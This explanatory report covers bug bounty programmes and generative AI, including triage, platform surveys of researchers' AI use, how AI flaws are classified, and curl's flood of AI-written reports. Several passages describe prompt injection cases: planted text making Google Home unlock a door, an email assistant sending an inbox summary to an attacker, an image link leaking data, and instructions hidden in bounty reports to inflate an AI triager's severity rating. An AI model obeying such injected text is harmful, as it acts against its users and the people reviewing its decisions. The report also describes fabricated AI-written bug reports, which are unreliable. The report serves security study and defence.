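# Bug bounty programmes and generative AI: how security researchers use it and attack it

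## How bug bounties work and where generative AI enters them

A bug bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products under published rules. These outsiders are mostly independent security researchers, and many call themselves hackers without implying anything criminal. Researchers in these programmes use generative AI models, which produce text, code or images on request, to find flaws in software. They also attack AI products to find flaws in them.

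A vulnerability disclosure policy is a set of published rules for reporting flaws, with or without a reward. Piao, Li and Woods explain in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) that such a policy can offer researchers recognition and some degree of safe harbour. Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. It matters because probing someone else's system without permission can break the law, even when the researcher means well. A bounty programme also offers payment. The organisation sets a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports.

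### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher opens two accounts at an online shop. Logged in to the first, she changes a number in the address of an invoice page, and an invoice from her second account appears. The shop's software checks that she is logged in but not whether the invoice belongs to the account she is using. She uses two accounts of her own because other people's data is normally off limits. Google, for instance, tells researchers in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* to target only their own accounts. Up to this point she has worked unpaid, and she would earn nothing for a week spent on a product in which she found no flaws.

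She then writes up the flaw and submits it. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, says in its *Post-Submission Guide* that it expects a descriptive title, numbered steps that reproduce the problem, a proof of concept (a working demonstration) and an account of what an attacker could realistically do with the flaw.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new and serious. The organisation can do this itself or pay someone else to, and HackerOne sells triage as an add-on. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system screens the report first, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. It may close the report, ask the researcher for more information or send it to a human analyst. If the analyst confirms the flaw, they write a summary with steps to reproduce it and suggest a severity and an award, but the customer decides. GitLab,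 which makes tools for software developers, tells its engineers in its *HackerOne Process* to "trust but verify" the conclusions of HackerOne's analysts, so two sets of people may check the same report.

A senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes checking a typical report, according to *Agents vs. agents*, the software company Elastic's account of its own programme. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* gives a much higher figure for the software company Splunk, at two or three hours for one report and five or six for a complex one. Both figures come from posts promoting AI triage tools that the companies had built for themselves, and a slow manual process makes such tools look better. Even at the lower figure, every bad report takes up staff time at the receiving organisation, while sending one takes almost no effort.

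A researcher can lose her reward at the duplicate check even when her report is valid. HackerOne's *Report States* defines a duplicate as an issue that someone has already reported or that the customer's team already knew about. It also allows the label when one fix resolves several reports. The first reporter normally receives the bounty, and a second researcher who found the issue independently is not paid.

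If the invoice flaw is new, someone has to rate its severity. Many programmes use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that turns answers about an attack, such as how much access it requires and how much data it exposes, into a score from 0 to 10. The analyst may suggest a rating, but the organisation decides it, and researchers often dispute the decision because it determines the bounty. Under rates that GitHub (2026) set in July, the code-hosting company's public programme pays $2,000 for a medium-severity flaw and $5,000 for a high-severity one. The organisation funds the bounty from a deposit or a credit card, and HackerOne passes the money on to the researcher and collects the tax forms.

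Finally, the shop's own engineers fix the flaw. They might add a few lines of code that compare the invoice's owner with the person requesting it. The researcher may test the fix, after which HackerOne marks the report as resolved and adds seven points to her reputation. She would have lost five points if the report had been judged "not applicable", and ten if it had been judged spam. HackerOne requires the programme's approval before she can publish her finding, though under one of its settings a resolved report becomes public by default if she asks and the programme doesn't answer within 30 days.

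In bug bounty statistics, a valid report is one that the receiving organisation has confirmed as a real flaw within scope, but not all platforms count that way. *Understanding substates*, from HackerOne's main competitor, Bugcrowd, describes an "informational" category for submissions that Bugcrowd classes as valid even though the customer rejects them, perhaps because it accepts the risk. Bugcrowd also uses "triaged" in two senses. On the same page, it describes a submission that "may be valid" and needs another look, but in Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* it means that a Bugcrowd engineer has confirmed the submission as valid and unique. Percentages of valid reports from different companies may therefore not be comparable.

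### Platforms and private programmes

HackerOne and Bugcrowd act as intermediaries between organisations and researchers. They recruit researchers, host the rules and reports, keep reputation scores and sell services to the organisations. In 2015 HackerOne took a 20 per cent cut of each bounty and Bugcrowd charged a subscription, according to Fortune's *HackerOne raises Series B* (2015). HackerOne now sells subscriptions as well. Its list price on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is $500,000 for twelve months, with a further fee if a customer pays researchers more than it committed to. Individual customers may well pay a different price.

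A public programme is open to anyone who meets the platform's basic conditions, while a private or invite-only programme is visible only to the researchers it invites. Every programme on HackerOne begins as private, and HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* warns that the number of reports can jump five- to tenfold when one opens to the public. According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, a researcher needs an established reputation, a clean conduct record and a non-negative score for report quality to receive invitations.

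GitHub runs both a public programme and an invite-only one. A critical flaw earns $10,000 in the first and at least $30,000 in the second. Researchers qualify for the invite-only programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers without a sufficient quality score get up to four submissions to prove themselves. GitHub introduced this limit partly to reduce AI-generated reports, and it is a fairly direct attempt to shift some of the work of triage back to the sender.

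In *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it*, Palant (2018) complained that researchers generally may not discuss the flaws they report to private programmes, or even mention that the programmes exist. Palant, who had reported flaws through both big platforms, concluded that the arrangement served the platforms' profits and was otherwise harmful. This secrecy makes the field hard to study, because outsiders can examine only the public part of the market and only the platforms can count the rest.

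### Generative AI as tool and as target

The first of generative AI's two roles is as the researcher's tool. The researcher from the invoice example could give a model the source code of an open-source shop program and ask it to list every page that displays a record without checking that the user owns it. She would then test the candidates herself. The flaw she reports is ordinary, and the shop need not use AI. Nitu describes researchers using language models to map attack routes and generate inputs that trigger a flaw.

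Some researchers hand the search for flaws to an AI agent, a model that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, running code or sending messages. HackerOne calls these agents "hackbots". Its *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* says hackbots made more than 1,100 submissions in the period covered by the company's 2025 report, and nearly half were valid. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, writes for HackerOne that researchers are responsible for the quality of a report whether a human or a tool wrote the first draft.

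In the second role, generative AI is the target. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes an example from the programme's rules in which an attacker plants text that causes Google Home, the company's household assistant, to unlock a door. The researcher who reports this has found a weakness in how an AI product handles the text it reads, though she may have used no AI in her own work.

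That example is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the system reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, according to a Microsoft manager in Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid, and the attacker is usually the user.

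AI that helps process bug reports can also be attacked through them. Elastic uses an AI system to help triage its bounty submissions, and its engineers consider prompt injection in the text of a report the most likely attack on that system. A dishonest researcher could write instructions into a submission telling the model to raise the severity rating. Elastic therefore does not let the model send public messages, and a person makes the final decision.

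### Why flaws in AI systems fit the older rules badly

The invoice flaw appears every time someone follows the steps, but a language model may answer the same input differently on each run. This makes the first step of triage, checking whether the flaw is real, harder. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, wrote that when Google staff fail to reproduce a report, they may be doing something wrong, the report may be mistaken, or the behaviour may occur about once in a hundred attempts. In that last case, if the attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the behaviour.

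The model the researcher used also matters, because closely related models respond differently and companies keep adjusting them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a useful report identifies the model, its version, the product used to access it and the reporter's location. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text.

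Duplicates are also harder to define. Two researchers who change the same number in the same web address have clearly found the same flaw, but it is less clear whether they have if they use different stories to get a model to produce forbidden text. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that the number of possible jailbreaks for a given model may be infinite. The rule that the first reporter gets the bounty is hard to apply when it is unclear what the first reporter found.

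Flaws in a model's behaviour can be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. Engineers can add a missing ownership check in an afternoon, but no single line of code causes a model to write an insult. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say that content problems at Google call for "long-term, model-wide safety training", and they direct such complaints to a feedback button inside the product. But engineers can sometimes prevent harm without changing the model. Microsoft (2025) describes a flaw in which an injected instruction made a model write a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the user's private data in the link. The user's browser sent the data to the attacker when it automatically fetched the image. After the outside researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw, Microsoft stopped the leak by blocking that way of sending data out, though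 the model may have remained as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

It is still disputed whether all this makes AI flaws a separate kind of vulnerability. Piao and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that AI flaws are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data and that no programmer wrote. The second is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Three cases show how well the second position holds up.

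Whether a prompt injection qualifies for a bounty depends on its result. Suppose an email assistant reads a message containing hidden instructions, summarises the user's inbox and sends the summary to the attacker. Any traditional programme would recognise the harm, since the attacker has obtained private data from a victim who did nothing unusual, and Google uses almost exactly this case as an example of a flaw it will pay for. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the things the same programme excludes, but Google pays for the leak that an injection causes, and treats an injection that merely makes a model say something odd as a content problem. Microsoft also treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

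Under the outcome view, a jailbreak that yields rude text is not a security flaw, even if a screenshot of it embarrasses the company. Only the person who typed the input sees the text, and nobody's account or data has changed. This reasoning is harder to accept when the forbidden content is dangerous. Instructions for making a weapon also appear only in the user's own session, but the people at risk are elsewhere, and a test that looks for a compromised account will miss them. Some AI companies handle this problem through separate paid challenges.

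A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true, is the easiest case to classify because it need not involve an attacker. It is a quality defect, sometimes a serious one, and users should report it as such. Google's abuse rules, which covered AI reports until the dedicated programme replaced that part in October 2025, put hallucinations in the same excluded category as jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session. They did accept wrong outputs that an attacker could reliably trigger in a security control. For example, it is a vulnerability if an attacker can reliably get a model that screens files for malware to pass a malicious one.

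The outcome view therefore settles most cases of the kind bounty programmes were built for. It leaves out harms to people without an account with the company, and it does not address reproduction or duplicates. Longpre and colleagues prefer the broader word "flaw", which covers any conditions that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition includes all three cases but gives triage staff much more to sort.

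### Who produces the evidence

Bug bounty platforms supply much of the evidence on how researchers use AI, through surveys and counts of reports and payments. HackerOne (2026) drew on 92,194 valid reports, $89.1 million in bounties and answers from 111 security leaders and 408 researchers. Academics study reports made to open-source projects and read companies' published rules, as Piao and colleagues did for 264 AI vendors. AI developers and university groups test how well agents find and repair flaws. Public databases record flaws and incidents in AI systems, and AI companies publish results from paid attempts to break their safeguards.

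Only the platforms have data on this scale, and they sell services related to what they measure. HackerOne advertises its annual report partly as a help to security managers who must "make the case for security investment" to their boards. In April 2026 it reported record submissions in the press release that announced a new product, h1 Validation. Lee's update that November said that report volume was at a record and that HackerOne's triage was coping better than before, and both claims suit a company that sells triage. This commercial interest is no reason to think the counts are false, since a platform can count its own submissions accurately and customers would notice a large exaggeration in their own queues. It is more likely to affect which figures the company publishes, what it counts as valid or as AI, and how it explains a rise. Outsiders without access to the private reports can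 check very little of that.

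## Surveys of security researchers and security managers

Bugcrowd and HackerOne have surveyed their researchers about generative AI for several years, and both find that a clear majority now use it. They have also asked researchers what they do with AI and whether they test AI products. HackerOne has also run several surveys of security managers about how they see the risks, as have others. The results depend on who answered and how the questions were worded, and the companies are often vague about both.

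### How many researchers use AI

Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) draws on more than 2,000 survey responses from hackers on the company's own platform, as well as interviews with hackers. It reports that 82 per cent used AI in their hacking work in 2025, compared with 77 per cent in 2024 and 64 per cent in 2023. It also says that most of those who don't yet use AI plan to start soon. It doesn't give the survey dates or the exact question, so it is unclear whether someone who had once asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in a report would count as a user.

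For its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), HackerOne surveyed 1,825 researchers online between 14 July and 8 August 2025, through the customer-messaging service Intercom. Only people who had submitted at least one valid report since June 2024 could take part. Of the respondents, 67 per cent used "AI or automation tools" to speed up their work and cut down on repetitive tasks. That category is broader than generative AI, since bug hunters were using automated scanners long before they had language models. HackerOne's press release for the same report gives the figure as 70 per cent and omits "or automation". The omission matters more than the three-point difference, because it presents a figure about automation in general as one about AI alone.

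ITPro's *Two-thirds of ethical hackers using generative AI in bug hunting* reports that 61 per cent of respondents to an older HackerOne survey said they were using and developing hacking tools based on generative AI. Using a chatbot is much easier than developing a tool, so the 61 and 67 per cent don't form a trend.

HackerOne surveyed researchers again in summer 2026 and received 408 answers, but its public summary does not give the share who use AI. That spring, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that nearly 90 per cent of the company's researchers use frontier models, the most advanced available. She cited no survey. The share could have risen from 67 to nearly 90 per cent in under a year, given how much the models improved in that time, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence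 than a survey.

The summer survey did ask about skills. Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, quotes Sprague's figure that 85 per cent of respondents are actively building their AI skills. This does not measure use either, because someone can work with a model every day without studying AI, or take a course and never use a model on a real target.

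The 15-point gap between Bugcrowd's 82 per cent and HackerOne's 67 per cent, both for 2025, probably has several causes. More than half of Bugcrowd's respondents were between 18 and 24, and about six in ten had been hacking for two years or less. HackerOne's respondents had all produced a valid report in the previous 14 months or so. The questions may also have differed.

### What researchers use AI for

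In HackerOne's 2025 survey, the most common use of AI was writing reports, at 69 per cent. The next most common uses were generating proofs of concept (50 per cent), writing or refining code that exploits a flaw (47 per cent), brainstorming (46 per cent) and summarising data (43 per cent). Thirty-eight per cent used AI to generate wordlists (lists of likely file names or passwords for a tool to try), 35 per cent to take notes and 32 per cent to automate reconnaissance, the mapping of a target before testing begins. Only 23 per cent were building or using an AI agent.

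HackerOne calculates each percentage from the people who answered that question. The share who write reports with AI (69 per cent) is higher than the share who use AI at all (67 per cent), most likely because non-users skipped the question about tasks. If so, about 46 per cent of all respondents write reports with AI (69 per cent of 67 per cent), and about 15 per cent build or use agents.

The most popular use therefore comes after the researcher has found the flaw. These surveys count a researcher who finds an exposed invoice by hand and asks a model to tidy up her English as an AI user, along with someone whose agent searches for flaws all night. The first researcher's use of AI doesn't affect how many flaws she finds, but it may save time for the people who read her report. However, Jessica Williams, writing for HackerOne, warns that reports written entirely by AI are often polished but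 technically shallow.

Bugcrowd's interviews and comments give a better idea of the daily work. One hacker pastes the output of scans and logs into a model, asks what looks unusual and which findings are probably false alarms, then tests the rest by hand. Others use models to read messy code or to understand an unfamiliar technology. A bug hunter called OxMoose describes a set of agents that turn screenshots, screen recordings, web requests and rough notes into a draft report, which OxMoose approves before it goes out. The agents run on open-source models, so unreported flaws aren't sent to outside AI companies. OxMoose also says that giving a model a live target "arguably crosses a line" until the AI's activity is authorised and auditable. These accounts, which Bugcrowd chose for a promotional report, are good evidence that people work this way, but they don't show how many do.

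Many researchers combine several tools. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, the percentages for individual web-based models add up to 189, so respondents used almost two each on average. The survey also found that 36 per cent used Burp AI, which adds a model to Burp Suite, a program for intercepting and altering web traffic. Cursor, an AI coding tool, was used by 26 per cent, and 23 per cent had written their own command-line tools around a model. A researcher who pastes details of an unfixed flaw into a web chatbot shares a customer's confidential information with another company, and 18 per cent named privacy as a barrier to using cloud-based tools.

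Bugcrowd says that more experienced hackers are "slightly more likely" to have adopted AI, and suggests that they know which parts of the job are tedious enough to automate. The company gives no percentages, and the group may be small. About 11 per cent of its respondents, or roughly 220 people, had been hacking for more than five years. If those are the experienced hackers it means, chance alone could move their figure by about five percentage points in either direction, so a slight difference may not be real. The result still counts against the idea that hackers use AI mainly to make up for inexperience.

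In 2025, 58 per cent of researchers told HackerOne that AI tools were weak at finding business logic flaws, and 39 per cent said the same of attacks that chain several steps together. A business logic flaw lets someone abuse a process even though the software works as its programmers intended, for example by claiming the same refund twice. In the 2026 survey, 68 per cent said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72 per cent named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, according to Zorz.

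HackerOne's payment data for the year to June 2025 only partly support this story. Valid reports of business logic errors rose by 19 per cent, but reports of flaws like the one in the invoice example rose by 29 per cent. Programmes paid an average of about $1,130 for a business logic report and about $635 for a report of cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser and that automated tools find easily. A researcher who moved from simpler bugs to harder ones could therefore expect more per report. But total payments for business logic errors fell by 5 per cent while the number of reports grew, so the average payment dropped by about a fifth. The survey answers came a year later, and the market may have changed by then.

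Only 12 per cent of researchers told HackerOne in 2025 that they thought autonomous tools would replace human hackers within three years, while 66 per cent expected the tools to make them more productive.

### How many researchers test AI systems

Finding flaws in AI products is a separate skill from using AI to find flaws. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 41 per cent of researchers said they already tested AI products or features as part of their work, but only 19 per cent listed AI among the kinds of product they focus on, compared with 96 per cent for web applications. The other researchers who test AI presumably do so when a chatbot turns up in a programme they already work on. The 19 per cent was about double the 9 per cent that HackerOne gives for 2024.

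It is harder to say how many feel able to do this work. HackerOne says that 58 per cent had improved their AI security skills, but elsewhere describes those people as also "integrating AI into their own workflows", so the figure may include some who had only learned to write better prompts. It also says that 82 per cent were developing skills in prompt injection, more than the 58 per cent developing AI skills of any kind. As with report writing, the higher figure probably comes from a smaller group who answered a follow-up question.

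Confidence seems to have been limited. When asked what held them back from adopting AI, 39 per cent named a lack of access to training or resources and 33 per cent a lack of practical experience or expertise in AI security. Bugcrowd asked its hackers which skills are most valuable and which are their own strongest. AI ranked second among the valuable skills, at 51 per cent, just behind software security. It was not among the five strongest skills, of which the fifth was social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), at 24 per cent. If AI was one of the options, fewer than a quarter of these hackers considered themselves strong in it.

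### What security managers say about AI risk

HackerOne's older results on managers are now mainly of historical interest. Help Net Security's *How human ingenuity continues to outpace automated security tools* (2024) reports that 48 per cent of security leaders told HackerOne in 2024 that AI was among the greatest risks to their organisations. Sixty-seven per cent said that an external and unbiased review, a service HackerOne sells, was the most effective way to reduce the risks of using AI.

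HackerOne commissioned the research firm UserEvidence to survey 99 HackerOne customers between June and August 2025 for its 2025 report. Of these, 78 per cent said their concern about AI risks had grown in the past year, and more than half felt unprepared and short of resources. HackerOne compares the 78 per cent with the previous year's 48 per cent as evidence of a shift, but the two questions measure different things. A manager whose concern rose from slight to moderate would be counted in the 78 per cent but might still not rank AI among the top risks.

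HackerOne (2026) ran a larger survey in January and February of more than 300 security leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. It screened for people who helped to track, manage or test their organisation's AI systems. It found that 94 per cent were operating more AI systems than a year earlier, and that 66 per cent formally tested at least 61 per cent of their AI systems. HackerOne subtracts 66 from 94 and calls the result a 28-point "AI Security Gap". The difference doesn't mean much, because one figure is about growth and the other is about testing.

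According to the headline of the same press release, 89 per cent of organisations that lack testing report more frequent AI-related attacks. In the text, 89 per cent is the share of leaders in the "gap" who reported any AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, compared with 84 per cent of all respondents. If the organisations in the gap are the 34 per cent that fall short of the testing threshold, the share among the rest was about 81 per cent. The difference between the two groups is then about eight points, which is roughly the margin of error for samples of this size, so chance could just about explain it.

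HackerOne also reports that organisations testing at least 91 per cent of their AI systems were 16 per cent less likely to report an incident, and it concludes that testing makes incidents less likely. A single survey can't establish that, since organisations that test thoroughly probably differ in other ways. In HackerOne's favour, though, testing uncovers vulnerabilities, so one would expect the organisations that test most to report more of them.

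Survey results depend heavily on how the question defines an incident. HackerOne's 2025 report quotes an IBM finding that 13 per cent of organisations had an AI-related security incident. A year later, HackerOne's own figure was 84 per cent. AI use grew in between, but HackerOne counted vulnerabilities as well as attacks, and it surveyed only people who already worked on managing AI.

Answers to questions about concern depend just as much on wording. In results for 2026 published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 92 per cent of security leaders were concerned about AI agents in the workforce, while 44 per cent were "extremely or very" concerned about language models from outside suppliers. The first figure seems to include people who are only a little concerned, so these results do not show that agents worry managers twice as much.

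Managers seem reluctant to leave testing entirely to AI. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a study by Cobalt, which sells security testing done by people. The study found that the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing had fallen by 20 percentage points. This isn't necessarily the collapse in trust described in the headline, since a company can trust its scanner and still pay people to look for what it misses.

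In its summer 2026 survey, HackerOne asked 111 security leaders who is responsible when AI gets a security decision wrong. Thirty-nine per cent said the chief information security officer takes the blame, and only 10 per cent had a formal framework for deciding who owns the decision.

### Margins of error and other sources of error

The usual margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number who answered. The margin is widest when p is one half. For 408 people, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/408) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for the other surveys.

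| Survey | Who could answer | Answers | Widest margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, 2026 edition | Hackers on its platform | Over 2,000 | 2.2 points |
| HackerOne, researchers, 2025 | Researchers with a recent valid report | 1,825 | 2.3 points |
| HackerOne, researchers, 2026 | Active HackerOne researchers | 408 | 4.9 points |
| HackerOne, managers, early 2026 | Managers who work on AI oversight | Over 300 | 5.7 points |
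| HackerOne, managers, summer 2026 | Leaders at firms with revenue of $100 million or more | 111 | 9.3 points |
| HackerOne, customers, 2025 | HackerOne customers | 99 | 9.8 points |

The margin-of-error formula assumes that the company chose people at random and that everyone it chose answered. Under those conditions, about 95 out of 100 such surveys would give a result within the margin of error of the true figure. Neither Bugcrowd nor HackerOne describes choosing people at random or reports how many of those invited did not respond.

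Bugcrowd's figure of 82 per cent could be too high or too low, depending on which researchers chose to answer the survey. Suppose that 70 per cent of a platform's researchers use AI and that users are twice as likely as non-users to respond, because the subject interests them. The 70 users in every 100 researchers then count double, and the survey shows 140/170, or 82 per cent. If 90 per cent use AI and non-users are twice as likely to respond, perhaps because they want to complain, the survey shows 90/110, which is also 82 per cent. Surveying ten times as many people would not show which case is true.

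Because these surveys recruit from a platform's own users, they also miss researchers who report only to companies that run their own programmes, such as Google, or directly to open-source projects. YesWeHack (2026), a European platform, surveyed its own community about AI tools, so its results have the same limitation. HackerOne's 2025 survey required respondents to have submitted a valid report recently. That rule suits a survey of competent researchers, but it excludes anyone who had sent only worthless reports, and some of those people may be the heaviest users of AI. The survey could therefore understate AI use among everyone who submits reports.

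A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish monthly use from constant use. Each researcher counts once, however many reports they send, although the time they spend varies widely. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 35 per cent of researchers spent less than ten hours a week hacking and 29 per cent spent 30 hours or more. If the busiest researchers are also the most likely to use AI, the share of reports that involve AI will be higher than the share of researchers who use it. Asking about AI use in each report avoids this problem, as in Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), where the share of reports declared to involve AI rose from 16 to about 66 per cent within months.

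Comparisons between years also need care because, as HackerOne warns, its yearly surveys use independent samples and don't follow the same people. The share of researchers building AI skills rose from 58 per cent of 1,825 respondents in 2025 to 85 per cent of only 408 in 2026. Sampling error on that difference is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the 27-point rise. A change in the type of person who answered could explain part of it, and so could the change from skills in "AI/ML security" to "AI skills" in general. HackerOne's 2026 sample of managers was not limited to its own customers, and it says the results are not directly comparable with those from earlier years.

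One of Bugcrowd's trends looks doubtful for similar reasons. The share of hackers who believe that AI increases the value of hacking rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024 and 74 per cent in 2025. A 50-point jump in one year is hard to believe when AI use rose by only 13 points in the same period. The question may have changed, or the 2023 figure may be wrong, as it matches that year's share for a different question, whether AI outperforms hackers.

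### An academic survey of penetration testers

Few independent surveys could serve as a check. *Beyond Automation* (2026), an academic study of penetration testing, is the closest. It has 167 valid responses, 103 of them from people in security-related jobs. In penetration testing, an organisation hires people to attack its systems. The work resembles bug hunting, but the rules are different and testers are usually paid for their time whether or not they find anything.

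This survey asked how often people use language models. Of the 167 respondents, 159 (95 per cent) used them at all, which is what a yes-or-no question would have measured, and 150 (90 per cent) used them in at least 26 per cent of their projects. Very few of these users, then, had only tried AI once or twice. That makes the platforms' high figures more believable, although someone who uses a model in a quarter of projects does not use it constantly.

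The tools were also more advanced than those in HackerOne's 2025 survey. Of the users, 54 per cent relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code, 21 per cent on agents built for penetration testing and 16 per cent on agent workflows they had customised. Only 9 per cent mainly used a chat window. HackerOne found 23 per cent building or using agents in summer 2025. The two surveys' groups and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is wide enough that much of it probably reflects real change. The platforms' 2025 lists of tasks and tools are therefore likely out of date.

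Many people used language models heavily, but fewer trusted them to work alone. Among those to whom the question applied, 93 per cent used the models in at least 26 per cent of cases when analysing vulnerabilities and choosing a line of attack. Only 44 per cent thought the models could do that work independently or with limited human checking.

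## Counts of reports made with AI

Bug bounty programmes' records can show how many reports arrive and how many are useful. HackerOne, Wordfence and the open-source project curl have all recorded steep rises in reports since late 2025. Their records show less clearly how much of the rise is due to AI, and programmes differ on whether reports have got better or worse.

### Volumes at HackerOne and Wordfence

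HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Lee puts the growth at 130 per cent over the same quarter of 2025 and 22 per cent over the second quarter of 2026. Lee dates the surge to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out. HackerOne gives these growth rates without the total number of reports.

The surge in reports was larger at public programmes than at private ones, because anyone with a tool can submit to a public programme. Programmes that cover open-source code had even higher submission rates. Duplicates have also risen, because several researchers run AI scanners over the same public code and report the same flaws. Reviewing a duplicate takes time and reveals no new flaw, even when the report is accurate.

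Submissions rose by 76 per cent in the year to March 2026, while the share that identified real vulnerabilities held steady at 25 per cent, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). The figures appear to be HackerOne's. At those rates, a programme that used to get 100 reports, 25 of them valid, would now get 176, 44 of them valid. It would have 19 more flaws to fix and 57 more bad reports to reject.

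Wordfence, a company that secures WordPress websites, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether AI had helped with each report. The share of reports that researchers said involved AI rose from 16 per cent in the first full week to about 66 per cent by April 2026. Wordfence also says that submissions had risen by 453 per cent since October 2025.

Declared AI use can't account for all of that growth. Suppose Wordfence received 100 reports before the rise. An increase of 453 per cent takes the number to 553, and if 34 per cent of those declare no AI use, that is 188 reports. Reports without declared AI use therefore grew by at least 88 per cent, even if nobody used AI at the start. Wordfence also describes the growth as "more than 4X", which may mean that volume rose to 453 per cent of its old level. In that case, reports without declared AI use grew by at least 54 per cent. Either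 many researchers used AI without declaring it, or something else also brought in reports.

### curl from 2019 to the end of its bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and software library that transfers data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. No company owns curl, and in mid-2025 its security team had seven members, most of whom did not work on it full time.

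The curl project opened its bounty programme on HackerOne in April 2019. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into, covered the rewards for many years. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme paid out more than $100,000 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities before it closed in January 2026.

Most reports were invalid long before anyone complained about AI. In its first five and a half years, the programme received 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 of them (15 per cent) as vulnerabilities and another 92 (19 per cent) as ordinary bugs with no effect on security. The remaining 65 per cent were neither, except for one that the team was still assessing. Stenberg nevertheless called the programme an "astounding success", because the team could dismiss most invalid reports within minutes. But he warned that a long, polished report of a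 false claim could take far longer to disprove.

In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, began to get many more reports of the kind maintainers call AI slop, which are plausible but worthless submissions written by AI. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one he received in May 2025. It described a supposed new attack on curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function said to be at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

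By early July 2025, only about 5 per cent of the year's submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed about 20 per cent as AI slop. The remaining three-quarters or so were neither recognisable slop nor vulnerabilities. He suspected AI was behind many of these too, but could not tell. The claim that AI caused the whole fall in quality is therefore an inference, though the timing makes it a reasonable one.

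AI was also finding real problems in curl at the time. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, wrote that the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15 per cent, or roughly 120, were real, and the team fixed them. Most were presumably ordinary bugs, so the figure isn't comparable with the share of confirmed vulnerabilities. Two people with good tools were also working with the maintainers, while many of the bounty reporters seem to have sent whatever a chatbot told them.

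Stenberg thought money was a large part of the explanation. The programme offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, and anyone could ask a chatbot to find one at almost no cost. Neither his bans nor HackerOne's reputation penalty worked, because offenders could open a new account the next day. On 31 January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

Money can't be the whole explanation. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the same four quarters, their report volumes were mostly flat or fell slightly, even though the same chatbots were available. At FOSDEM, the open-source conference where Stenberg spoke, an audience member described a project that had never paid a bounty but had seen reports rise by 600 per cent. Stenberg says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than others.

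### curl since the bounty ended

The effect of ending rewards was unclear in the first weeks. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* then noted that reports had become less frequent but that some slop had already arrived through the new channel. The project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, which could itself have discouraged people from reporting. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying rewards.

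In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 per cent, and more of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all seemed to involve AI.

Stenberg soon found that good reports could be harder to cope with than bad ones. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote in late May that he was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through work on one release, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. He was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and for the first time his wife had raised concerns about his hours. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers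 could rest.

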